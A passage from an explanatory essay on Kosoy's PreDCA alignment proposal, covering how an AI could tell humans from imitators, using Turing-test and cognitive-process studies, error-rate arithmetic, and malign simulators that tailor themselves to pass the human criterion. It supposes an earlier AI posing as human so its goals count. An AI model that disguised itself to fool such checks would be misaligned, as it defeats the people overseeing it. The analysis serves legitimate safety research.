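Architecture may offer a compromise, because cells or software could implement the same wiring diagram. The AI could perhaps check whether a hypothesis runs the intermediate steps of a brain model as well as producing its final choices. A test of the agent's policy alone couldn't do this, since many differently organised programs can produce the same policy. The AI would also have to know which steps really happen, and PreDCA's test for running programs may get this wrong, as Soto also argued.

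Soto seems right about cells and watts. A watt, for example, has no obvious meaning in a universe that is a grid of switches. His conclusion looks too strong for wiring and learning rules, which designers may be able to state in computational terms if that flaw can be fixed.

### Emulations and implants

Suppose researchers scan an engineer's brain and run an emulation of it. A physical test rejects the emulation because it has no cells. An architectural test accepts it if the program reproduces her brain's wiring, but may reject a simplified version that makes the same choices by a different method. A functional test accepts both versions, unless it includes a speed limit and the program runs too fast. Designers could call any of these results an error only after deciding whether the AI ought to serve an emulation, which is an ethical question.

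If the engineer has electrodes implanted in her own brain, she easily passes a physical test, because the implant leaves nearly all her neurons in place. If surgeons instead replaced her neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, she would at some point fail a test that counts neurons, even though her behaviour never changed. She could still pass an architectural test if the devices kept the old connections.

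Implants probably won't raise anyone's functional speed far above the human range. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a high-capacity implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second. Jiang expects better decoding to bring real gains, but expects those gains to level off. He notes that nobody has measured whether the brain contains a faster stream of unexpressed thoughts. A minimum speed requirement would be a greater danger than a maximum to people who depend on implants. One device that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second.

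Implants also make it harder to tell which signals express a person's choices. A decoder may detect a word the engineer considers but suppresses, or a movement she prepares but cancels. Jiang argues that such a signal becomes her communication only when she selects and confirms it. If the AI treats everything the decoder detects as her behaviour, it may recognise her as human but infer that she wants something she decided against.

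## Whether behaviour still separates people from programs that imitate them

Nobody can test a criterion for recognising humans on aliens or hostile simulators. The closest available substitutes are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of human writing to produce text of their own. They aren't human, but they can behave much as people do. If a behavioural signature can't separate people from these programs, it probably won't exclude an imitator with far more computing power.

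### Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the person. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The judge sees only the words, so it doesn't matter whether the machine produces them by thinking as people do or in some completely different way.

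Turing based his test on conversation because it can cover almost any human activity. Some critics think the test is too easy, because judges are fallible. Others think it is too hard, because the machine has to lie while the person only has to be honest.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with the human and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages.

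The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some of the models received little more than an instruction to convince the judge. Others also received a persona, a description of a particular kind of person to play. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
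| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, to check that the judges could recognise a weak machine. They mostly did, but almost a quarter of the time they mistook it for the human.

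If judges could not distinguish a machine from a person, they would choose the machine as the human about 50 per cent of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases, so they were responding to real differences but misreading them. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human correctly 73 per cent of the time.

The judges had trouble partly because of what they asked about. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they based them on something a witness didn't know, since a machine imitating a person has to hide knowledge that most people lack. Deeply nested sentences might expose a machine for the same reason.

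Longer conversations did not help judges much. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

A smaller test in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result. Judges identified the witness correctly in 17 of 36 games and wrongly in 16, and were undecided in three. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would do better than chance, because the model would have to cope with the Finnish language and culture. With so few games, though, the result is also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time.

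Machines do worse in some other settings. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people could still pick out the AI participants, whose messages were on average more than three times as long as the human ones. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation. Listeners judged the best system to be human 38 per cent of the time in English and 37 per cent in Chinese, compared with 87 and 70 per cent for real human speakers. This gap may reflect the state of voice technology more than anything about minds.

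### Evidence that judges miss

A judge can fail because the two witnesses' words contain no evidence of which is the person, or because the judge overlooks evidence that is there. A classifier would also fail in the first case, but it might succeed in the second because it can look for patterns that people don't notice.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these possibilities using short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. People and language models answered questions about the stories. More than 3,800 human judges then saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to identify either the machine's answer or the human's. When they looked for the machine's answer, their sensitivity, where zero means guessing, fell from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5. When they looked for the human's, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27.

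A simple statistical classifier could still distinguish human answers from machine answers, however, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It was correct about 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people were, with a sensitivity of about 2 in both versions of the task. GPT-4 was a poor judge. When asked to find the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually the machine's.

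The useful features changed from one model to the next. Length was the best clue to GPT-4 but a much weaker clue to GPT-5, while punctuation became more informative. A classifier built around length would have gone out of date within one generation of models. Typing errors and punctuation are also rather superficial marks of a human mind, and an AI could hardly rely on them to find the engineer in a hypothesis about the whole universe.

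### Judging by process

The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine with no more intelligence than a jukebox could pass Turing's test by looking up each reply in a gigantic list of sensible conversations. Such a machine is impossible to build, but it shows why someone might prefer to judge an agent by how it arrives at an answer.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, tested this idea with 30 tasks, mostly classics of cognitive psychology, that each took less than a minute. In one, the participant names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Others involve remembering strings of digits, judging whether one shape is a rotated copy of another, or choosing between money now and more money later. They compared 97 people from Prolific with 50 runs of the whole set by each of GPT-5, Gemini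 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For every task, the researchers recorded one measure of output, such as accuracy or points won, and several of process. The process measures included how often a participant repeated a choice after winning, whether errors increased as a list got longer, and how much information someone gathered before deciding. For example, on CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, people and models were equally good at selecting all the tiles containing some object, but they clicked the tiles in different orders.

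The researchers then trained a classifier on each task to tell people from models. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen model run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Measures used | 13 tasks with similar performance | 17 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Process | 0.88 | 0.87 |

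(The paper also reports an average of 0.77 for output over all 30 tasks, which doesn't fit these figures. They imply about 0.69.)

The large gap on the 13 tasks arises partly because Rmus and colleagues grouped those tasks together for having similar output from people and models, so output was bound to separate the two badly. The other 17 tasks are a fairer comparison, and on those process leads output by only 0.87 to 0.80. Some of that lead may come from having several process measures per task and only one for output. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in the answer.

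Some of the separation could also reflect how the models took part rather than how they think. The models saw still images of the screen and replied with written instructions, which software turned into clicks, while people watched the screen continuously and moved a mouse. Even so, 0.88 is a substantial result on tasks where performance was the same, and measures such as how a player responds to a loss have little to do with the mouse.

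"Process" in this experiment means the detailed course of behaviour, not what happens inside the participant. All these measures are properties of an agent's policy, so an AI that knew the policy could calculate them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues for a stricter standard called strong equivalence, which requires a machine to carry out the process of cognition as well as display its results. Like a test of the brain's architecture, this standard would work only if PreDCA could identify a program's inner steps.

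### Centaur

GPT-5 and its rivals learn from human writing, but their makers don't train them to reproduce human results in psychology experiments. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name that was built to do this. The researchers started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable parameters, and trained it further on written transcripts of about 160 psychology experiments. The model had to predict each of the participants' choices, more than 10 million in total.

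Binz and colleagues built Centaur as a single model of human behaviour across many kinds of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (the version published in Nature in 2025) notes that prospect theory describes how people choose but not how they learn, plan or explore. For people who were not in its training data, Centaur usually predicted behaviour better than models that psychologists had designed for each task. Binz and colleagues also reported that it generalised to familiar experiments with a new cover story, experiments with a changed structure, and new kinds of task.

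*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives an example of how accurate these predictions are. In a game where one choice leads to another and the chances of reward keep changing, Centaur's average error score was 0.51, which corresponds to giving about 60 per cent probability to the option the person took. Another model scored 0.59, or about 56 per cent, and guessing between two options would give 50 per cent. Centaur did better than the other model, but individual people remained hard to predict.

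Predicting people is also easier than imitating them. Suppose the engineer plays a hundred rounds of a card game. Centaur sees her actual first forty choices before predicting the next one, so a wrong prediction in round ten doesn't affect later predictions. If Centaur plays the game itself, each choice builds on its own earlier ones, and small deviations from human behaviour can add up. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur was worse at imitating people than at predicting them. In a card-sorting test outside its training, in which players must work out a rule that changes without warning, it made many more errors than people because it stuck to old rules or lost track of the current one. A model designed for that test was better at both predicting people and behaving like them.

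### A model of the mind or of its outputs

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) also criticises Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it does not specify how people reach their choices. The paper argues that Centaur would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a human mind produced them.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur performs many different tasks. A person in a memory experiment remembers things and a person in a gambling experiment gambles, but in both cases Centaur continues a story about a participant, and only the text differs. The paper accepts that Centaur may be very good at continuing such stories.

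In the two-step game, some people plan ahead by working out where their first choice will lead, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. When Centaur played the game itself, it reproduced the human mix of planners and repeaters. Yet *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives it a score of zero for planning mechanisms, because nothing in it explicitly evaluates first choices by their consequences. The score doesn't quite settle whether Centaur plans, since a trained network can perform a calculation that nobody built into it. But the case does show that matching the human pattern doesn't prove that a program uses a human mechanism.

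Other evidence favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), researchers derived theories from Centaur's simulated choices, and these theories also held for real people. It probably helped that the experiment was similar to those in Centaur's training, gave no feedback and made each choice independent of the last. The paper recommends using human participants when a task is further from the training data.

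For a classifier, which tests Centaur would pass matters more than whether it counts as a model of cognition. If the critics are right, Centaur might pass a test of choices on familiar tasks for the wrong reason, but it should fail a test of architecture.

### What happens when models become more human-like

Rmus and colleagues measured how closely Centaur and other imitators could match the way people work through a task. Because Centaur handles only text, they used three tasks that are easy to put into words: a gambling game with four decks of cards, a card-sorting test, and a game in which players pay to uncover information before deciding.

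The researchers compared the average process measures of people and models, in units of the typical spread of scores. The average gap was between 1.07 and 1.65 for the three leading commercial models but only 0.44 for Centaur. They also trained five ordinary language models of different sizes in two ways. Training them to reproduce people's individual choices in a task left an average gap of 0.40. Training them to match the human process measures as well reduced it to 0.22. The smallest model came closest, with a gap of 0.06, so human-like scores on a known test don't require a very capable program.

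A separate classifier then sorted runs into human and machine. Every machine run that it accepted as human was a false accept:

| Model | Measures used in training | Other measures, same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 0–8% | – | – |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| Trained on choices in the task | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on process measures too | 66% | 39% | 20% |

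(The commercial models and Centaur had no training on these particular measures. Their figures in the first column are for comparison.)

Training models to match the measures directly helped a lot when the classifier used those same measures, and one model passed as human in 90.5 per cent of runs. The advantage shrank when the classifier looked at other aspects of the same task, and almost disappeared when the model had to do a different task. There, the trained models passed 17 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the best of the ordinary models they started from, so they had learned little about human behaviour beyond the measures they were trained to match.

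These false accepts may also overstate how human the imitators had become. The researchers trained the classifier only on people and unmodified models, so one that was also trained on deliberate imitations might find new differences. The participants were also a small group from one website, and three text-based tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about human behaviour as a whole.

### From today's models to other imitators

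The evidence so far suggests that a behavioural signature lasts until someone trains a model to reproduce it. Differences in answer length mostly faded between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The process measures in the three tasks distinguished people from commercial models, whose makers had no reason to target those measures, but other models learned to match them from the data of fewer than a hundred people. Measures left out of the training distinguished people from these models better, especially in unfamiliar tasks.

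Rmus and colleagues therefore suggest continually generating new tasks instead of relying on a fixed set. This makes sense for a website, which can change its tests faster than attackers can study them, but it gives PreDCA less protection. A civilisation that simulates the AI has the AI's code, including its human criterion and any procedure for inventing new tests, so the civilisation can find out in advance what the AI will measure.

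On the other hand, Jones and Bergen's judges saw only a few minutes of conversation, whereas the AI could in principle examine an agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do when nobody was testing it. GPT-4.5 passed as human 73 per cent of the time with a persona and 36 per cent without one. Both behaviours are part of the same program's policy, so an AI that could examine both would not be fooled by the persona alone.

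But present imitators may fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to more powerful ones. Rmus and colleagues attribute the poor results on new tasks to the practical obstacle that nobody has a description of human cognitive processes that carries over from one task to another. Their experiment therefore shows what some models of 2025 could learn from particular data, but it doesn't establish a limit for every possible imitator. A civilisation that could fully simulate the engineer's brain wouldn't need such a description. It could run an emulation of her and copy its responses, and on any task where it did so, no measure of choices would distinguish the imitator from her.

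## How rough the criterion can be

No signature examined so far separates every human from every other agent, so a classifier built from these signatures will make mistakes. The number of mistakes PreDCA can tolerate depends on how the AI uses the classifications, which serve two purposes.

The AI gets rid of malign simulations with a test called the alarm, which discards any hypothesis with a plainly alien precursor. In the remaining hypotheses, it applies a human criterion to distinguish the people it will serve from animals, extinct hominids and earlier AIs.

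The alarm can miss most aliens and still catch a malign hypothesis that contains many of them. Suppose a thousand simulators are among the precursors in such a hypothesis, and the alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of recognising each one. If those chances are independent, it misses all thousand only about once in 23,000 times (0.99<sup>1,000</sup>). But if it goes off even once for the engineer, her cat or her great-grandmother, it discards the true hypothesis, so it must almost never go off for anything that lives on Earth.

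The human criterion can be less accurate about people, at least in the original protocol, because the AI combines the goals of everyone it accepts. Leaving out one person in a hundred at random would hardly change the combined goal, and neither would including a few cats among billions of people. The errors become serious if the people left out have something in common, or if the animals included outnumber the people.

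### Twenty weak features

Suppose the criterion checks 20 features, such as whether working memory holds about four items, and that 99 per cent of humans and half of non-humans have each feature. Each feature alone excludes only half of non-humans, but if the features are independent, only about one non-human in a million has all 20 (0.5<sup>20</sup>).

Requiring all 20 also rejects many people. The chance that a human has every feature is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82 per cent, so the criterion would reject almost one person in five. Designers can avoid most of these false rejects by allowing a few failures:

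| Features required | Humans accepted | Non-humans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 82% | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 19 of 20 | 98.3% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 18 of 20 | 99.9% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 17 of 20 | 99.996% | 1 in 780 |

Checking more features can reduce both kinds of error at once. A criterion that checked 40 features and allowed up to four failures would accept 99.995 per cent of humans and about one non-human in 11 million.

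Whether one in a million is good enough depends on how many non-humans there are. Take 8 billion people and a thousand animals for each of them. The strictest criterion in the table would accept 6.5 billion people and about 8 million animals, which is a tolerable mixture. If there were 10 million animals for each person, as there might be if the AI counted insects as agents, it would accept 76 billion animals, almost twelve for every human. (An insect would probably fail far more than half of the features, so this exaggerates the problem. But a test that works on a sample with equal numbers of people and animals can still fail on the whole population.)

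### Features that go together

The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the features being independent. Suppose one non-human in a thousand has a mind with roughly our limits, and therefore a 95 per cent chance of having each feature. Such agents are too rare to change the overall rate for any single feature, which stays at about half, so a designer who checked the features one at a time would notice nothing wrong. But each of these agents has a 36 per cent chance of having all 20 features, so about one non-human in 2,800 would meet the criterion, nearly 400 times as many as if the features were independent.

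More features of the same kind wouldn't help much. With 40 of them, and no failures allowed, about one non-human in 7,800 would pass, compared with one in a trillion if the features were independent. Resource-rational analysis gives a reason to expect correlated features, because limited time and computing power may produce several human habits at once. Features with unrelated causes, such as a limit on memory and an inborn preference for faces, should work better than a long list of biases that all come from having to think quickly.

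Human failures may be correlated too. If 1 per cent of people lacked all 20 features and everyone else had all of them, the strict criterion would accept 99 per cent of humans instead of 82, but allowing two or three failures would no longer help it accept any of the rest.

### Weighing evidence against costs

Counting features is crude because some are better evidence than others. The likelihood ratio weights each result by how much more often it occurs in humans than in non-humans. In the example with 20 independent features, each feature an agent has multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each one it lacks multiplies it by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. An agent with 18 of the 20 features therefore has a ratio of 1.98<sup>18</sup> × 0.02<sup>2</sup>, or about 88.

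Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that a test which accepts every case above some likelihood ratio is the best available in one sense. No other test with the same rate of false accepts has fewer false rejects. The best threshold depends on the numbers and costs involved:

accept if the likelihood ratio > (N/H) × (C<sub>accept</sub>/C<sub>reject</sub>)

N is the number of non-humans and H is the number of humans. C<sub>accept</sub> is the cost of a false accept and C<sub>reject</sub> is the cost of a false reject.

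If there are a thousand animals for each person, and accepting a cat does as much harm as leaving out a person, the threshold is 1,000. The AI should then accept an agent that fails one feature, whose ratio is about 8,700, but not one that fails two. If accepting a cat does only a hundredth as much harm, the threshold falls to 10 and the AI should also accept an agent that fails two.

Now suppose the non-humans are hostile simulators that again outnumber humans a thousand to one, and that accepting one is a million times as bad as leaving out a person. The threshold ratio rises to a billion. Even an agent with all 20 features has a ratio of about 860,000, so no result on these tests would justify accepting anybody, although the same features can be good enough for excluding cats.

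A classifier can also decline to answer. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer, it should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent sure. PreDCA's "irrelevant" label works a little like declining, because the AI neither discards the hypothesis nor serves the agent. The label is a sensible default for an odd creature near a distant star, but a bad one for the engineer, because the AI then ignores the engineer, and for a simulator, because the simulator's hypothesis survives.

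The AI could ask its user instead of guessing. In a discussion with Christiano about AIs that predict what their users would do, Kosoy sketched a way to decide when to ask. Designers would assume that malign hypotheses have total weight at most ε and that the true hypothesis has weight at least δ. On a yes-or-no question, the AI adds up the weights of the hypotheses that support each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses can't have determined the result, and the AI acts on that answer. Otherwise it asks the user and drops every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer.

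The number of questions grows roughly as log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is one in a thousand and δ one in a million, the AI needs about a thousand questions, which a patient user could answer. But Christiano thought ε/δ might be 2<sup>100</sup> or more, in which case the AI could never finish asking. Kosoy agreed that a malign simulation could gain a very large advantage by simplifying the bridge rules.

### Learning from humans alone

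Researchers can measure how often cats and language models have a given feature, but they have no aliens to measure, so the figure of one half in the examples is only an assumption. Statisticians call this problem one-class classification because all the data come from one class. For example, a factory might have a thousand recordings of healthy engines and none of the failure its engineers fear most.

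A common solution is to draw the tightest boundary that encloses, say, 99 per cent of the examples, and to treat anything outside it as foreign. The examples can be used to estimate how often this test will reject a member of the class, but not how many outsiders it will accept. Suppose the human range for working memory is three to five items. If alien memories were equally likely to hold any number from one to sixteen, three aliens in sixteen would pass. If most minds with limited resources ended up with room for about four items, nearly all of them would pass. Data about humans can't settle which of these assumptions is right, however much is collected.

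The alarm needs a wider boundary than the human criterion, since it must not go off for animals or earlier AIs. Designers have examples of both, but every species or program they add widens the boundary, so more aliens fall inside it.

The boundary must also allow for ordinary human variety. With 500 independent features, each unusual in 1 per cent of people, fewer than one person in a hundred would be normal in every respect, so a boundary that excluded anyone with a single unusual feature would exclude almost everyone.

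Even the error rate for humans is hard to establish when it has to be very low. If researchers test n people chosen at random and the alarm never goes off, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need to test about three million people without an alarm. They also can't take a random sample of everyone who has ever lived, so they would have to assume that a hunter from 40,000 years ago resembles the people they can test.

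### What a false alarm costs

By a common demographic estimate, some 117 billion people have ever lived. Suppose that all of them count as precursors, and that the alarm wrongly labels one human in a million "malign". That would be an impressively low error rate for almost any test, but it would produce about 117,000 false alarms, and a single one is enough to discard the true hypothesis. (Kosoy gives no error rates. This calculation only applies her rule to an invented one.)

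The rate would have to be about one in 12 trillion for a 99 per cent chance of no false alarms. Demonstrating that rate by testing people would take some 35 trillion volunteers, about 300 times the number of humans who have ever existed. Animals are precursors too, which makes the requirement even stricter.

False alarms may also count against the true hypothesis more than against malign ones. A simulator could start its simulation shortly before the engineer switches on the AI and forge the records of earlier history. That hypothesis would contain far fewer humans who could set off the alarm by mistake than the true one, which contains every human in history. If the alarm also didn't detect the simulator, an oversensitive test would reject the true hypothesis and keep the malign one.

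The alarm should therefore go off only for agents that are plainly alien, or the AI should examine far fewer agents. At an error rate of one in a million, examining a thousand agents carries about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. Kosoy's later idea of finding the user by causal closeness would reduce the number of agents to examine.

### Tests with errors on one side only

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, described a deliberately one-sided test in 2008, though for a different purpose. An AI trying to predict people very accurately might build models so detailed that they were people themselves. Discarding a model that had predicted badly might then kill someone, and an AI that tried a trillion such models could kill on an enormous scale without anyone intending it.

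Yudkowsky proposed to prevent this with a test he called a nonperson predicate. It outputs 1 for every person, and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A model that gets a 0 therefore cannot be a person, but one that gets a 1 may or may not be. *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*, a short notice that dates the proposal to 27 December 2008, gives the same requirement in terms of consciousness. The rule must identify every conscious mind as conscious, but it may also include some unconscious ones.

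One-sided tests can be possible where a complete test is not. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But a program with no loops or jumps certainly stops, and that is easy to check. The check says nothing about programs with loops, many of which also stop. Yudkowsky hoped that simple checks of this kind would quickly clear most of the models an AI needs, and that it would rarely have to consider the difficult cases. He admitted that he had no useful example. (A test that always outputs 1 meets the definition, but it never clears anything.)

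Designers can combine one-sided tests without accumulating errors, because these tests never clear a person. If ten independent tests each clear half of all non-persons, together they clear all but one in 1,024. Ten independent ordinary tests that each wrongly cleared 1 per cent of people would together wrongly clear almost 10 per cent.

PreDCA's alarm could follow the same pattern. "Malign" would mean that the agent certainly doesn't come from Earth's past, but designers couldn't conclude anything if the alarm stayed silent. For instance, the alarm could go off only for an agent with more computing power than all the brains and computers that have ever existed on Earth combined. No human, cat or earlier AI could set it off, and designers could know this without testing three million people.

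Such an alarm would miss a simulator that used less computing power. It could also go off for a superintelligent alien that merely lived in our universe. And the guarantee would hold only if the AI measured computing power correctly, which is difficult for the reasons discussed under the capability filter.

### Attackers who fit the test

The calculations with 20 features treat non-humans as a random sample. Soto objected to a rough model of human cognition because attackers are not a random sample. The AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and wherever the designers draw the boundary, that search will probably turn up an attacker just inside it.

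Soto's main worry is broader than the model of cognition. PreDCA's hypotheses determine what the AI does, so the range of hypotheses may be as large as the range of programs the designers could have written for the AI. The original alignment problem was to pick a safe program from that range. If the classifier removes bad hypotheses only approximately, Soto sees no clear reason why this should be easier than approximately removing bad programs, as many other proposals try to do.

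The disagreement is partly about which kind of error matters. Average-case error is the share of agents in a fixed population that a test misjudges. Worst-case error depends on whether the test misjudges any agent at all. A test that lets in one non-human in a million has a very low average error. But an attacker that can try ten million unrelated disguises should expect about ten to work, and the chance that none works is less than one in 20,000.

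Goodhart's law describes the same difficulty. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until a school teaches only how to pass the exam. Likewise, a limit of four items in working memory may be good evidence of a human mind among agents that have no reason to fake it. Selecting agents for passing the test, however, will favour those that have the limit but lack everything else that usually goes with it. The imitators in the experiment by Rmus and colleagues showed a mild form of this, doing much better on the measures they had trained on than on others.

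Simulators that read the AI's code could deliberately select for passing the test. The AI's preference for short hypotheses could have the same effect unintentionally, because it gives the most weight to the shortest malign hypotheses that survive the test. Even on Earth, an earlier AI that knew about the criterion might try to pass as human so that its goals would count. The engineer's great-grandmother, by contrast, was not trying to pass or fail the test. Average error rates are therefore appropriate for estimating how many people and cats the AI will misclassify, but they give no assurance that the criterion will withstand attackers.

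Soto's argument is strongest against features that an attacker can fake without hurting its plan. A simulator can give up a large working memory, or pretend to, and still run its simulation, but it can't do without the computing power the simulation needs. A test for that power may still fail, but an attacker could pass it honestly only by giving up the attack.

### What it costs an attacker to look human

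Kosoy asks for less than a worst-case guarantee, since the alarm only has to catch most malign hypotheses by probability mass.

"Most" looks too weak as it stands. In Kosoy's illustration, the attackers lead the true hypothesis by 100 bits, and they would stay far ahead even if an alarm caught all but a billionth of the malign weight. If the lead were only 5 bits, an alarm that caught 99 per cent of that weight would leave them with about a third of the true hypothesis's weight. How rough the alarm can be therefore depends on the size of the lead, which nobody knows.

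The test can be measured in bits as well. A malign hypothesis loses its lead if passing the test requires the attackers' universe to be so unusual that describing it adds more bits than the lead. For attackers that pass by luck, each independent feature that half of them lack adds one bit, because the hypothesis has to specify the half that have it. Twenty such features would add 20 bits, leaving 80 bits of a 100-bit lead. A hundred would cancel the lead, provided the designers allowed a few failures so that most humans still passed.

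The length of the test also limits how many bits it can add to a hypothesis. If a simple universe contains many civilisations, and at least one of them passes, a hypothesis can pick it out as "the first civilisation that passes this test". That takes little more than the length of the test itself. A 50-bit test therefore could not cancel a lead of 100 bits, whichever features its designers chose. Reaching 100 bits isn't demanding, since that is the length of about a dozen typed characters and even a very rough model of the brain would be longer.

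The more serious difficulty is that agents may be able to disguise themselves as human without making the hypothesis that describes them any longer. In the simple universes of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, goal-directed beings evolve from the laws without any further description. If those beings decide to alter themselves to look human, that decision also follows from the laws.

Kosoy's alarm has an advantage against disguise because it examines every precursor. The simulators' ancestors count as precursors, since they could have prevented the simulation by wiping themselves out. They lived before anyone thought of deceiving an AI, so their descendants can't disguise them. But to benefit from this, the alarm would have to recognise ordinary aliens of modest abilities. It would then also go off for similar aliens in our own universe if any of them could have interfered with the AI's creation.

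Attackers with human ancestors would escape even a test based on an agent's precursors. In another history of Earth, people might lose control of an AI that later simulates an engineer and her workshop, perhaps using scans of human brains. The AI's precursors would be people, cats and older computers, and a classifier that treats earlier AIs as irrelevant could overlook the attacker itself. Only a test of capability would be likely to catch it.

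Such an attacker should have a smaller lead, because its universe has the same laws as ours and specifying them takes just as many bits. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wei Dai argues that if the real and simulated planets are in universes with the same laws of physics, the hypothesis that the AI is on the real planet would be about as long as the hypothesis that it is in one particular simulation. But if a civilisation runs a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real planet, together they have a lead of about 40 bits. His argument assumes that civilisations quite often become able to run such simulations and choose to do so.

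For attackers in other universes, the same discussion compares the length of their laws of physics with the length of a pointer to our particular planet and AI. It isn't clear which is longer. But the attackers must have evolved, because a hypothesis that specified intelligence directly would be longer than one that simply pointed to our planet. The same should apply to looking human. If the resemblance doesn't arise by itself and the hypothesis has to specify it in detail, the ordinary explanation of the AI's observations may well be shorter.

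Designers could also try to shrink the lead instead of making the test stricter. Kosoy suggested to Christiano that the AI could judge laws of physics by their simplicity but use a separate prior for bridge rules, one that gives every hypothesis a large allowance for them. A simulation would then gain little from having simple bridge rules. Christiano found this approach rather frightening, because attackers might exploit any other flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would not help them, because a flaw that favoured one kind of universe would favour attackers from that kind of universe, who would probably share the bias and target universes like their own.

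### Kosoy's replies to Soto

In her replies to Soto's critique, Kosoy wrote that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. The AI would still discard hypotheses that didn't have exactly one user, but she considered this test much simpler than the original classifier.

Soto doubted that any procedure designed by humans could remove every attack from such a vast range of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that the number of possible attacks in cryptography is also vast, yet some protocols are immune to all of them if the assumptions of the model and some widely believed conjectures about computation hold. Soto accepted that the variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible.

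The comparison with cryptography shows that a worst-case guarantee can exist, but it doesn't provide one for PreDCA. Cryptographic protocols typically depend on a secret key and on limits to the attacker's computing power. A simulator would have the AI's code, so the human criterion can't be kept secret from it, and the simulator might have far more computing power than anything on Earth. PreDCA would need some other obstacle that attackers can't overcome.

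Kosoy's candidate is the need to simulate the user convincingly. She hopes to turn this into a theorem that rules out every malign hypothesis, but the theorem would have to cover those that simulate only a crude copy of the user.

Soto also suggested that a hostile program might develop within the procedure that the AI uses to update its hypotheses, without belonging to any single hypothesis. A test of precursors would then never be applied to it, however precise the test was. Kosoy answered that the AI should use an algorithm that mathematicians have proved, or at least have good reason to conjecture, converges on the correct hypothesis. Nobody has yet produced such an algorithm for an AI of this kind.

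According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a guarantee should establish that the AI is aligned, meaning that it approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The user's beliefs matter because an AI that started from very different ones might settle on a malign hypothesis that the user would never have endorsed. If Kosoy could prove that PreDCA meets this standard, the precision of a human criterion would matter much less, but the AI would still have to work out which agent is the user.

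## Finding the human by causal position instead of by properties

The tests so far all depend on an agent's properties. Kosoy also proposed identifying the user by causal position, meaning how directly the user and the AI affect each other. If this works, the AI can identify the engineer because she is sitting at its terminal, whether or not her working memory holds four items.

### Measuring a causal link

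To find out whether one agent affects another, the AI imagines that the first agent acts at random at some moment. It then works out how much could be learned about those actions from the second agent's later observations. The actions have to be random because agents can be correlated without affecting each other. If the AI prints a greeting at nine every morning and a colleague next door arrives at nine, we can infer something about the printing from his arrival, even though neither causes the other. Random printing would remove the correlation. The AI only calculates what would happen under a given hypothesis, so nobody has to run the experiment.

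Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. For an action A and an observation O, it is

I(A; O) = Σ p(a, o) log<sub>2</sub> [ p(a, o) / (p(a) p(o)) ]

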